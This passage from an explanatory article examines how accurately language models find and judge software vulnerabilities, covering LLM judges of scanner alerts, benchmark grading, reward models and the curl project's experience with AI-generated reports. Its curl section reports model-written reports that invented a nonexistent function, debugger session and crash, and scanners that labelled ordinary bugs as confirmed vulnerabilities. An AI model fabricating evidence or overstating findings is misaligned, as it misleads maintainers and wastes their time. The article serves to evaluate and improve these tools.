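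The other report was probably right, and Snyk accepts that its own scanner probably missed a real flaw. That application pasted an identifier into the text of a query before passing it to a function called `prepare`, which is the mistake MITRE warns about with prepared statements. Repeating the scans had not filtered out either report, so a person had to read the code to tell the false alarm from the flaw.

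### Three models and one shared finding

Different models disagree even more. In Echo's comparison of Mythos, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, only one of the 121 findings left after filtering came from all three models. Filtering had cut the total from 446, but Mitchell reports that it removed repeats, unreachable issues and documented behaviour as well as false alarms, so the cut doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

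When one model reports a flaw and another doesn't, usually either the first has raised a false alarm or the second has missed a real flaw. The amount of disagreement alone doesn't show which error is more common.

Echo found both missed flaws and false alarms. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) describes a real flaw that lets malformed input crash a service. Only Mythos found it. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack. The models also rated 55 findings "high" or "critical". When Echo tested all of these, 13 didn't work, 11 worked but did less damage than the model had claimed, and 31 kept their rating.

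Some disagreements were about what counts as a vulnerability. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour. Echo rated it low based on its own test.

Some of the difference between the models' lists is also due to chance, because Echo ran each model only once on each project. A finding on one model's list had about a 16% probability of being on another given model's list, compared with 54% for repeated runs of the same model in Snyk's test. This suggests that the models really do differ in what they flag. But Snyk's applications were tiny and one of Echo's projects had more than 80,000 lines, so two runs of the same model might have overlapped much less on Echo's code.

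Echo has a commercial interest in reporting little overlap between models' findings, because its press release, published by IT Business Net as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), promotes a product that runs several models. In *beyond fable*, the security consultancy SRLabs also found that four models together covered many more categories of vulnerability than any one of them. But each additional model brings its own false alarms, so a longer combined list is useful only if enough of the additional findings are real.

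Echo's checks also have a weakness, because GLM-5.3 wrote the test attacks for every model's findings, although Echo considered it the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit. Some of the 13 findings that failed may have been real flaws for which GLM-5.3 couldn't write a working test. The 66 lower-rated findings weren't tested this way, so the 121 probably still include false alarms.

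Agreement between the models didn't prove that a finding was sound either. All three models flagged the same eight issues, and Echo then filtered out seven of them.

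## Checking a given claim: scanner alerts, crash evidence and benchmark grades

A warning from a scan is a claim that needs checking. A second language model can check it, and researchers use models in much the same way to grade answers to benchmark tasks. Some of these judges receive only the code along with the claim, while others also receive a crash record or a published description of the flaw.

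### Sorting a scanner's alerts

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined 433 alerts from the static analyser that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, uses on its advertising software. Of these, 328 were false. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to inspect an alert, so the false ones would take them 55 to 109 hours. Systems that combined a language model with static analysis kept most of the true alerts and removed 94% to 98% of the false ones, which would leave 7 to 20 false alerts to inspect.

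Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, tested two ways of making such a judge more reliable. One is a consistency check, in which the system gives the model the same alert several times and compares the verdicts. The system accepts the verdict if they agree; otherwise, a person has to look at the alert.

The other method also starts with several runs, but then shows the model the reasoning from each run and asks it to choose a verdict. Suppose the model reports an overflow in two runs but in a third points to a line that prevents it. A majority vote would confirm the false alert, but a model that compares the arguments could reject it.

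Wagner, Mueller and colleagues (2025) used voting and step-by-step reasoning to check alerts from a real project and from the OWASP exercises. Both techniques made the models much better at recognising false alerts, and some models found about 62.5% of them.

Klieber and colleagues tested three OpenAI models as judges, o4-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-OSS-20b, on three collections of programs. Juliet contains small artificial programs with planted flaws, SV-COMP comes from a competition for program-checking tools, and FormAI contains programs written by a language model. With the consistency check, plus the comparison of reasoning on FormAI, the models reached a recall of at least 98% and a specificity of at least 94.8% on every collection.

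In calculating recall, Klieber and colleagues count a real bug as caught if the system flags it for repair or for manual attention, which suggests that an undecided alert about a real bug counts as a success. An undecided alert about harmless code would then count against specificity, because the system has not dismissed it. On that reading, the system confirmed or left undecided at most 5.2% of the false alerts. The recall figure doesn't separate the real bugs that the judge confirmed from those it left to a person, so we can't tell from it how many were left undecided.

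The results on Juliet may partly reflect memorization, since o4-mini could often identify the test programs even after the researchers had disguised them. Klieber and colleagues therefore base their broader conclusions mainly on FormAI, for which they assigned the reference labels by hand and kept them unpublished.

### When repeated verdicts disagree

A consistency check works well against random errors. Suppose that each run is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that the system accepts a verdict only if all $n$ runs agree. Then

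$$
P(\text{right}) = (1-p)^n, \qquad P(\text{wrong}) = p^n,
$$

and the remaining alerts are undecided. With an error rate of 10% and three runs, the system gets 72.9% of the alerts right and 0.1% wrong, and leaves 27.0% to a person.

The consistency check does not catch an error that the judge makes every time. GPT-OSS-20b, one of the models that did well here, had wrongly flagged the repaired FreeBSD function in all three of Fort's runs, so that false alarm would have passed the check.

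A system that abstains can also look better than it is if its accuracy counts only the cases it decided. In the example with random errors, the judge would decide only 73% of the alerts and be right on 99.9% of those. *VulnSAGE* (2026), which tests another judge of scanner alerts, therefore reports both decision coverage (the share of alerts with a definite verdict) and an accuracy that counts every "uncertain" as an error. In the example, that accuracy would be 72.9%.

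Zheng and colleagues' swap rule also looks for contradictions between repeated verdicts, but it records them as ties, while the consistency check passes the case to a person. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ties on CodePrefBench were unplanned, and nothing in the benchmark prompted anyone to examine them further.

Klieber and colleagues also looked for evidence beyond the model's reasoning. They had the model write a program to trigger the alleged flaw, then checked whether the program was a valid demonstration. The check rejected every program aimed at a false alert, so a valid one was strong evidence that the flaw was real. Failure to produce a valid program was not strong evidence that the alert was false, because a model may fail to demonstrate a real flaw.

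### A judge that reads crash reports

A crash is good evidence that something is wrong, but the cause may not be the flaw in question. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, had to deal with this problem when they graded AI agents that were trying to trigger 344 known flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. Their grading system runs each submission on the vulnerable version of the software, on a version with the patch, and on the latest version. A language model then reads the output of all the runs, together with the submission and a description of the flaw, and gives one of three verdicts:

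| Verdict | When the judge gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | The vulnerable version crashes in the expected source files with the expected type of error, the other runs worked properly, and neither points to a different bug |
| Unsure | The same crash occurs and nothing points to a different bug, but a run on the patched or latest version failed for a technical reason, such as a missing file |
| Illegal | The vulnerable version doesn't crash in the expected way, or the other runs point to a different bug |

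Lee and colleagues compared this judge with two fixed rules. The lenient rule accepts any crash of the vulnerable version. The strict rule, which resembles the one in several earlier benchmarks, also requires the patched version to run cleanly. Six agents attempted every flaw, and 464 attempts were successful. Added up over all agents and targets, the results were:

| Grader | Attempts credited | Wrongly credited | Successes missed | Precision | Recall |
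|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rule | 581 | 117 | 0 | 79.9% | 100% |
| Strict rule | 289 | 29 | 204 | 90.0% | 56.0% |
| Language model | 455 | 4 | 13 | 99.1% | 97.2% |

The strict rule, which demands a clean exit, missed so many successes because a patched program can stop with a harmless error message, fail for a technical reason, or crash because of a closely related bug. The model could read the messages and tell whether they cast doubt on the original crash.

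These errors would have changed the comparison between agents. On V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, the agent running GPT-5.5 triggered 49 flaws and the one running Claude Opus 4.6 triggered 23. Under the strict rule, their counts were 18 and 17, so they would have looked about equally good. Under the lenient rule, their counts were 58 and 42.

The reference labels came from the researchers' manual review of every submission the judge had verified and the 132 rejected ones that had crashed the vulnerable version. The other 3,354 rejected submissions didn't crash that version, so they can't have triggered the flaw. These easy rejections don't inflate the judge's precision or recall, since neither counts correct rejections. But the reviewers selected cases by the judge's verdict, so they probably knew each verdict and may have been more inclined to agree with it.

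The judge answered "unsure" for only 22 of 3,957 submissions. The benchmark counts "unsure" as a success by default, and on review 20 of the 22 were successes. *VulnSAGE* instead counts the answer as an error, and Pinzger and colleagues in effect counted it as "safe". Abstention and accuracy rates are therefore hard to compare across studies.

### Matching a finding to a known flaw

When a tool reports several possible flaws in a function, researchers need to know whether any of them is the one developers later fixed. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) tested five auditing tools on 50 functions with recently published vulnerabilities and used GPT-5.4 to make this check. For each finding, the judge received the public description of the vulnerability, the developers' message about the fix, and the patch, and decided whether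 the finding explained the same flaw. The tools ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers chose a judge from another company because models tend to favour answers from their own family.

Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. In both disagreements, the judge had rejected a finding that correctly described the known flaw.

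The 96% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most findings match no known flaw. The five tools produced 912 findings on the vulnerable functions and correctly explained a known flaw 122 times. If each success corresponds to one matching finding, a random sample of 50 would contain about seven matches, and a judge that rejected everything would agree with the students on about 43, or 86%. Both errors were also misses, the type that such a judge would make.

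Liu and Böhme also verified every match the judge had accepted and found one mistake, so its precision was about 99%. They then examined the 11 flaws that their own tool, Creed, appeared to have missed, and found that the judge had wrongly rejected Creed's explanation in two cases. Counting those two would raise Creed's published recall from 39 out of 50 (78%) to 41 out of 50 (82%).

A finding that matches no known flaw may still be correct. When the researchers inspected the first finding that Creed reported for each function, 23 matched the known vulnerability, 14 described other real ones, and 13 were false. A benchmark that treated every unmatched finding as a false alarm would put the precision of these first findings at 46% instead of 74%. The judge would not be at fault, because its task was only to decide whether each finding matched the known vulnerability.

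*ABSENTIA* (2026), a study of missing permission checks in web applications, narrows the judge's task further. A simple program first discards findings that concern the wrong files or web addresses, which cut 6,398 findings from Semgrep's scanner to 66. The judge then compares each remaining finding with the known flaw. It does not read the application's source code, so it can't improve a vague finding by working out the flaw itself. It also isn't told which tool wrote the finding.

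A security researcher repeated 85 of these decisions without seeing the judge's answers and agreed on 81. The sample contained every match that the judge had accepted and only some of its rejections, so it has fewer easy cases than a random one. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.91. It is defined as

$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},
$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. With 81 of 85 in agreement, a kappa of 0.91 implies that chance would account for only about 48%.

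### Grading code from its text

Grading is harder in benchmarks of secure code generation. A model has just written the code, so there is no published flaw to compare it with and usually no crash. The judge has to decide whether the code is secure by reading it.

Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, trained a judge called VC-Judge from Meta's Llama 3 8B to grade code from 20 models on their benchmark, CoV-Eval. The prompt names the weakness that the task is likely to provoke, and the judge checks only whether the code has it. This is easier than searching for every possible flaw, but code that avoids the named weakness and introduces another can still pass.

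VC-Judge's training data included 216 model-written answers to CoV-Eval's tasks, which three master's students had labelled, and the 531 programs in the benchmark's detection test. The rest came from BigVul, one of the older collections in which Ding and colleagues had found many wrong labels. Training on the benchmark's own tasks probably makes the judge better at grading further answers to them, so agreement with people on those tasks would be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar code.

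The detection test in CoV-Eval shows how easily a score can mislead. Its main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Two small models, Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B, had the highest F1, 94.64%, just ahead of GPT-4o. But 477 of the 531 programs appear to be vulnerable, and a judge that flagged everything would then score

$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \times 477}{531 + 477} = 94.64\%.
$$

Both models had a recall of 100%, so they almost certainly flagged everything. This test can't support Mou and colleagues' conclusion that most models identify vulnerable code effectively, because the best scores go to models that don't distinguish vulnerable code from safe code.

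Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealSec-bench*, start from an analyser's alerts instead. Models write functions for real Java projects, and CodeQL scans the result. If CodeQL raises an alert, three language models each give an opinion on it, and a final judge reads their arguments and decides whether the alert is false. On 89 alerts that people had reviewed, the figures in the paper correspond to these counts:

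| Method | True alerts kept (of 40) | False alerts kept (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL alone | 40 | 49 |
| With three voters | 34 | 20 |
| With three voters and a final judge | 39 | 11 |

The voters dismissed six true alerts, and the final judge restored five of them and also removed more false ones. This supports the idea behind Klieber and colleagues' reasoning comparison, that a judge can do better by weighing arguments than by counting votes. Wang and colleagues give the final precision as 81.7%, but their counts of 39 true alerts and 11 false ones make it 78%. Either figure is a large improvement on CodeQL's 44.9%.

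The 98% recall covers only code that CodeQL flagged. Code without an alert counts as secure, and no model or person reviews it, so the final judge can correct CodeQL's false alarms but not its misses. CodeQL missed most of the known vulnerabilities in the C and C++ test by Li and colleagues. It may do better on these Java tasks, because the researchers used CodeQL to find the original flaws. But a model that rewrites a function may introduce a flaw that no CodeQL rule covers.

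In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with only 0.6 billion parameters. They tested it on 400 vulnerable and 400 safe samples from CyberNative, a public collection of programming tasks that each come with a safe and an unsafe answer. The judge classified 95.5% of the samples correctly. CodeQL got 50.2%, no better than guessing, and GPT-5.5 got 57.5% because it flagged 305 of the 400 safe samples as vulnerable.

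Such a small model is unlikely to understand security better than GPT-5.5. More plausibly, training taught it how safe and unsafe answers differ in this kind of data. It could do very well just by recognising a few risky functions, as may happen on CodePrefBench. Some of GPT-5.5's 305 flags may also be justified, because a "safe" answer avoids the flaw in its unsafe partner but may have others.

Xu and colleagues partly address this concern by also testing the judge on 142 Python samples written by models and labelled by people, where it again did much better than CodeQL. Still, they use the judge to measure a method that gives the coding model a list of likely weaknesses and standard remedies. Code written with such a list could look more like the dataset's safe answers even where the remedy doesn't work. The method raised the average share of code that the judge rated safe from 33.9% to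 91.2%. On CWEval, a benchmark that runs the code against security and functionality tests, the share that passed both rose from 49.7% to 69.6%. The tasks and measures differ, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the judge rated too much code safe, but the test result is safer to rely on.

### From a wrong verdict to a wrong score

A judge's errors affect a benchmark score in a predictable way if they are equally common for every model under test. Let $s$ be the true share of secure code that a model writes, $r$ the judge's recall and $q$ its specificity. The judge passes secure code with probability $q$ and vulnerable code with probability $1 - r$, so the reported score is

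$$
qs + (1-r)(1-s) = (1-r) + (r+q-1)\,s.
$$

False attributions lower the score and misses raise it. Both errors also shrink the difference between models' scores, multiplying it by $r + q - 1$. The table applies this formula to the error rates that Xu and colleagues measured, for two hypothetical models that write secure code 30% and 90% of the time.

| Judge | Recall | Specificity | Reported score, true value 30% | Reported score, true value 90% |
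|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 37.5% | 63.0% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 23.8% | 13% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet | 89.8% | 33.0% | 17% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.0% | 38.3% | 20% | 36% |
| Fine-tuned 0.6B model | 97.0% | 94.0% | 30% | 85% |

CodeQL would give both models the same score. GPT-5.5 would rank them correctly, but taken literally, its scores would mean that even the better model usually writes dangerous code. The formula doesn't cover a judge that always flags one safe library call, because that judge's error rates differ from model to model.

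The same errors matter when a judge's verdicts are used to train other models. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with 8 billion parameters for this purpose. The model being trained writes several answers to a task. The judge checks each answer for a named weakness and gives it 2 points if the code seems secure and 0 if it seems vulnerable.

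A judge that rewards only security would also reward an empty file, which has no vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues therefore compare each answer with the one that the model gave before training. The total reward is

$$
R = f + v + \ell + v\,\ell\,(1 + a),
$$

where $f$ is 1 for the correct format, $v$ is the judge's 0 or 2, and $a$ measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1. The length term $\ell$ is 1 if the new answer is of similar length, and falls to −2 if it is far shorter or longer. An empty file in the correct format, with a similarity of zero, gets $1 + 2 - 2 - 4 = -3$ points even though the judge calls it secure.

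An ordinary answer of similar length with a similarity of 0.8 earns $1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6$ points if the judge calls it secure and 2 points if the judge calls it vulnerable. A false attribution therefore lowers a secure answer's score by 5.6 points, and a miss raises a vulnerable answer's score by the same amount.

What the model learns depends on how these errors are distributed, because the training method compares answers to the same task. If the judge flags every answer, none gains an advantage and the model learns nothing about security from that task. If it flags only the answers that use a certain safe call, training teaches the model to avoid that call. The judge awards an average of $2q$ points to secure code and $2(1-r)$ to vulnerable code. The difference is $2(r+q-1)$, so the factor $r+q-1$, which shrinks differences between benchmark scores, also shrinks the reward for writing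 secure rather than vulnerable code.

The judge that Wu and colleagues trained is far from accurate, with an average recall of 81.2% and precision of 59.4% over four test sets. On PrimeVul, its precision was 50.3%. If half of the functions in that test set were vulnerable, the judge flagged about 80% of the safe ones and nearly the same share of the vulnerable ones. Its training data included PrimeVul, so training on a dataset doesn't always produce a high score on it.

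Training with this judge still helped. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model from Alibaba, wrote secure code in 47.6% of the test tasks before training and 54.0% afterwards. When the researchers trained it without the judge's reward, it reached only 48.1%, so most of the improvement depended on the judge. The benchmarks' own checkers produced the final scores, which guards against counting gains that only reflect learning to score well with the judge. On CWEval, which checks code by running tests, the model's score rose from 40 to 46 of 119 tasks.

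A noisy judge can apparently still help train a model if it favours secure code on average. The new tasks may also have been easier to judge than PrimeVul's functions, because Wu and colleagues wrote each task to provoke a particular weakness and told the judge to look for it.

### Better evidence or a larger model

The most accurate judges in these studies had a crash report, a patch or a published description to work from, and the least accurate had only code. The judges also had different tasks, so these results do not establish that evidence matters more than the size of the model. Comparing a crash report with a description of a flaw mostly requires careful reading, while deciding whether new code is secure requires considering everything an attacker might try.

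Comparisons within a single study are more informative. The judge in SEC-bench Pro made no errors on the two browser engines, where crash reports give the exact file and line. All 17 of its errors were on the Linux kernel, where some runs failed for technical reasons and some reports showed a related but different type of crash. The same model judged both groups, so the difference probably comes from the evidence, although kernel flaws may also be harder to tell apart.

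*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tests whether the model should make the final decision. Its system, Evident, handles static-analysis warnings about Android kernel drivers. A language model reconstructs the context the analyser needs to examine a warning properly, and the analyser then decides. Methods that let the model decide often removed more false alarms, but with every model in the study they also dismissed confirmed bugs. In another test, the model was given the analyser's result and made the final decision. It usually followed the analyser. When it didn't, it removed no additional false alarms and sometimes dismissed a confirmed bug.

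Size alone doesn't determine how well a model judges either. The 0.6-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-5.5 on CyberNative, and both saw the same code, so its advantage came from training rather than better evidence. But a stronger model can judge much better from the same evidence. In the tests by Pinzger and colleagues, all the judges could search the project's source code, and Opus 5.5 separated vulnerable functions from repaired ones about twice as well as the much smaller Qwen 3.8.

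Evidence can also be wrong. Liu and Gao point out that studies of systems combining models with analysers usually measure only the end result, so they don't show how the model treats correct and incorrect evidence. A model that accepts whatever the analyser reports will look reliable as long as the analyser is right. To separate the effects of evidence and model size, researchers would have to give small and large models the same claims with correct evidence, with misleading evidence and with none.

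## What open-source maintainers received in 2025 and 2026

When someone sends a language model's false alarm to an open-source project, a maintainer (one of the people who look after the project's code) has to work out that it is false. The fullest account of this work comes from curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes regularly about the security reports the project receives.

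### Crashes that never happened

Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes a team of seven maintainers who handled three or four reports a week in September 2025. (A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) Most reports did not identify a security problem, and the team dismissed them quickly. Others took hours or days to assess and usually involved several people.

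Language models made up some of the reports. Stenberg's slides for a talk in October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describe one that attributed the flaw to a function that does not exist and supported the claim with a made-up debugger session, crash and processor register contents. Crash records were good evidence in SEC-bench Pro because the researchers' own system ran the software, but a crash log that a stranger pastes into a report proves nothing until a maintainer reproduces the crash.

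In the last week before the new year, the team received nine reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly mail of 27 December 2025. Some of the others took a long time to debunk, and one report was 736 lines long.

Until then, curl had paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities. A reward gives people a reason to submit a model's claim without checking it, since the sender loses almost nothing if the report is wrong. The project ended the rewards on 1 February 2026. It also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a platform for security reports, but returned to the platform on 1 March, still without rewards. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg calls leaving HackerOne a mistake.

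Fewer reports arrived at first, but Stenberg wrote in his weekly mail of 12 February 2026 that it was too early to draw conclusions. Some invented reports were still coming in. It is still hard to say how much ending the rewards achieved, because the project changed platforms at the same time and the reports improved soon afterwards.

### Real bugs, wrongly called vulnerabilities

By late May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every report of the past few months had involved AI to some extent. ("Slop" means worthless AI output.) The new reports were usually accurate, if far too long, and often came with a working demonstration of the problem. The models were still bad at judging whether a bug was a vulnerability and how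 severe it was, a difficulty Stenberg says human reporters share.

Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, saw the same change across open-source projects. According to ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), a project that received reports from language models in 2025 could expect most of them to be slop. In 2026 such a report probably described a real bug, though it was often wrong about the bug's severity or whether an attacker could exploit it. Aas gives no counts, but his impression agrees closely with Stenberg's.

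Palo Alto Networks' false positive rate of about 30% in May 2026 looks much better than curl's experience, but the company was searching its own products and could decide for itself what counted as a bug. Axios reports that it found 75 bugs with the new models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. XBOW, which sells AI-run security tests, had an experience more like curl's. It found that Mythos was extremely good at auditing source code but weaker at validating exploits, and that it sometimes overstated a finding's practical importance.

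Better reports did not reduce the work at curl. A maintainer can disprove a claim about a nonexistent function with a text search, but a report of a real bug takes longer because someone has to work out whether it could hurt any user. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes reports in which a model has found a strange sequence of calls or combination of options that makes curl misbehave. Often no real program would use curl that way, or the failure would happen every time, so a developer would notice it at once.

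The curl project received about ten reports a day in one week of October 2026, according to Stenberg's weekly mail of 24 October. Spending an hour on each would take more than one person's working day. The project had already refused all vulnerability reports in July to give its maintainers a rest. From 26 October, it asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where more volunteers could help assess them.

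Critics of the new rule feared that someone might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg thought the risk was small because researchers hardly ever understate what they have found. If he is right, most errors in severity are overestimates, and a maintainer can't expect underestimates to balance them out.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos

On 6 May 2026, the curl project received the results of its first Mythos scan, which covered 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one, which was of low severity (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

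The three false positives concerned shortcomings that curl's API documentation already describes. Whether such behaviour is a flaw depends on what the function is supposed to do and what the calling program is supposed to handle. A judge can't always determine this from the function's code, just as the text of a call to `subprocess.run` doesn't show how Python handles the arguments. The scan's line count covered two source directories, so Mythos may not have read the documentation.

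According to the scan's description of its method, the model rechecked every candidate finding against the source code before recording it. All five findings passed this check. Rechecking could catch a misread line, but it was unlikely to correct a mistaken idea of what curl's functions are meant to do.

Mythos was more accurate about ordinary bugs than about vulnerabilities. It listed about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. He saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the tools curl had used before, which had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in less than a year. As he acknowledges, the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, so the totals are not a fair comparison. A single scan of one unusually well-tested project is also weak evidence of how Mythos would perform on others.

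### Forty-five claims and five vulnerabilities

A larger sample followed in November, when curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner. This service scans open-source projects that sign up for it. Anthropic normally has people review findings before it sends them, but Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page explains that projects in this programme receive theirs without that step. The first batch for curl contained 23 findings labelled as ordinary bugs and 45 labelled as vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45:

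| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for anything that needed fixing. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities.

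Part of the gap comes from curl's standards. The project had recently begun to reject flaws that seemed too unlikely to matter, some of which it would previously have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports had turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% here, and some of that difference may be due to the stricter rule rather than to the scanner. Maintainers' decisions are the ground truth for evaluating a judge of real reports, and curl's criteria for those decisions changed during the year.

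The share of confirmed vulnerabilities is also a poor measure of how reports improved. It was 11% in the December week (one report in nine) and 11% again in this batch. That figure doesn't show the change that both Stenberg and Aas describe, because an invented crash and a real but harmless bug count as the same error.

The completely wrong report warned of a vulnerability in curl code that was correct. Maintainers who followed its recommendation would have replaced that code with a version that had the vulnerability.

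### Checking a claim and its fix

curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks reporters to explain a problem briefly in their own words and not to paste in long explanations by a model. Someone who has to summarise a finding must first understand it, which may expose some false claims before they reach the project. The networking company Cisco, which published a blueprint for AI security tools in May 2026, had little success with telling models to be more careful. According to Axios, it got better results by requiring claims that can be checked and then having the system check them.

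In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an OpenSSF guide, Wheeler warns developers not to assume that a model's patch is complete, because it may handle only one special case, break something else or add a new vulnerability. At curl, some of the scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

The guide cites conflicting evidence on how often such fixes work. In a study by the software company 1Password, models fully repaired complex vulnerabilities and left the program's behaviour materially unchanged in only 26.0% of cases. A later review criticised the study because some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing. The review found that 86% of the patches stopped the attack that the study supplied. The reviewers note that this measure is too generous, since a patch can stop one attack and leave the flaw open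 to others.

The PatchBench benchmark tested whether agents could fully repair flaws in C and C++ code and leave the program working. The best agent succeeded on 59% of the 213 tasks, and all the agents failed on the same 67. So a reporter who confirms only that the original demonstration of a flaw no longer works has not shown that the patch fully repairs it or that the program still works.

### What Anthropic's ledger can and can't show

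Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software through Project Glasswing, the programme under which it first shared Mythos. By 2 November 2026 it claimed 37,966 findings and had listed 7,349 of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the small number of fixes as a failure. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the subject. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks the listed findings down as follows:

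| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

A report can be correct and still go unfixed. Two weeks after the scanner's batch arrived, curl had still not dealt with eleven of the bugs that its maintainers had agreed were real. Other projects may have fewer people, or may have made fixes that the ledger doesn't record. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 findings as patched by the projects. VulnCheck found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about twice the number marked fixed.

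A fix doesn't prove that a reported bug was a security flaw, because maintainers also fix ordinary bugs. Duplicate reports are some evidence that a flaw is real, but different models can raise the same false alarm.

For the findings that maintainers have received, the ledger allows almost any precision. Suppose that every withdrawn finding was false and every fixed one was true, and leave out the duplicates. If all the unfixed reports are false, precision is

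$$
\frac{217}{217 + 419 + 4{,}866} \approx 4\%,
$$

and if they are all true, it is

$$
\frac{217 + 4{,}866}{217 + 419 + 4{,}866} \approx 92\%.
$$

Anthropic reports a true-positive rate of 94.2%. According to KIberblick, this rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as valid. Counting these as valid is reasonable for measuring whether the model described a real problem, but maintainers can't use the rate to predict how many reports will lead to a security fix.

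VulnCheck argues that curl's experience casts doubt on Anthropic's 94.2% rate. It cites an early count in which the maintainers had rejected 19 of the first 34 reports as vulnerabilities and confirmed six. The final count was five confirmed out of 45, so the maintainers apparently reversed one verdict, unless the early count included a report from another sender. However, most of the rejected reports described real bugs, and the reports sent to curl had not gone through the human review on which Anthropic's rate is based.

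### Filtered reports and uncounted misses

Maintainers' accounts are weaker evidence than experiments about how well models judge code security, partly because people filter most reports before anyone at the project sees them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives a count of more than 29,000 candidates, of which people had been able to review only about 6,000. Independent researchers also choose what to send. A project may therefore receive accurate reports because the model judged well or because a careful person removed its mistakes.

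In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits AISLE with 35 published CVEs in curl, more than anyone else has found, and praises its accurate findings and the skilled people behind them. This record is much better than AISLE's tests of single models on isolated functions would suggest, but it reflects the combined work of the models, the surrounding system and the staff.

A maintainer also sees only what a judge flags. Nobody knows how many flaws curl contains, so nobody can calculate the recall of a tool that scans it. Maintainers also don't count the safe functions that the tool correctly passes. In an experiment such as PrimeVul, by contrast, the researchers know which functions had a vulnerability and can count the misses.

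Occasionally a second tool finds some of the flaws that the first one missed. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then scanned the same project and sent 29 reports, at least six of which became CVEs. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), the source of this account, is promotional but reproduces Stenberg's posts. Maintainers can most easily judge a tool by counting its false alarms, and the two tools that missed these flaws did perfectly by that measure because they reported nothing further.

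curl's release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities. One was of high severity, the first at that level since 2023, as Stenberg reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Any of them that were already in the code in August were also misses by both tools.
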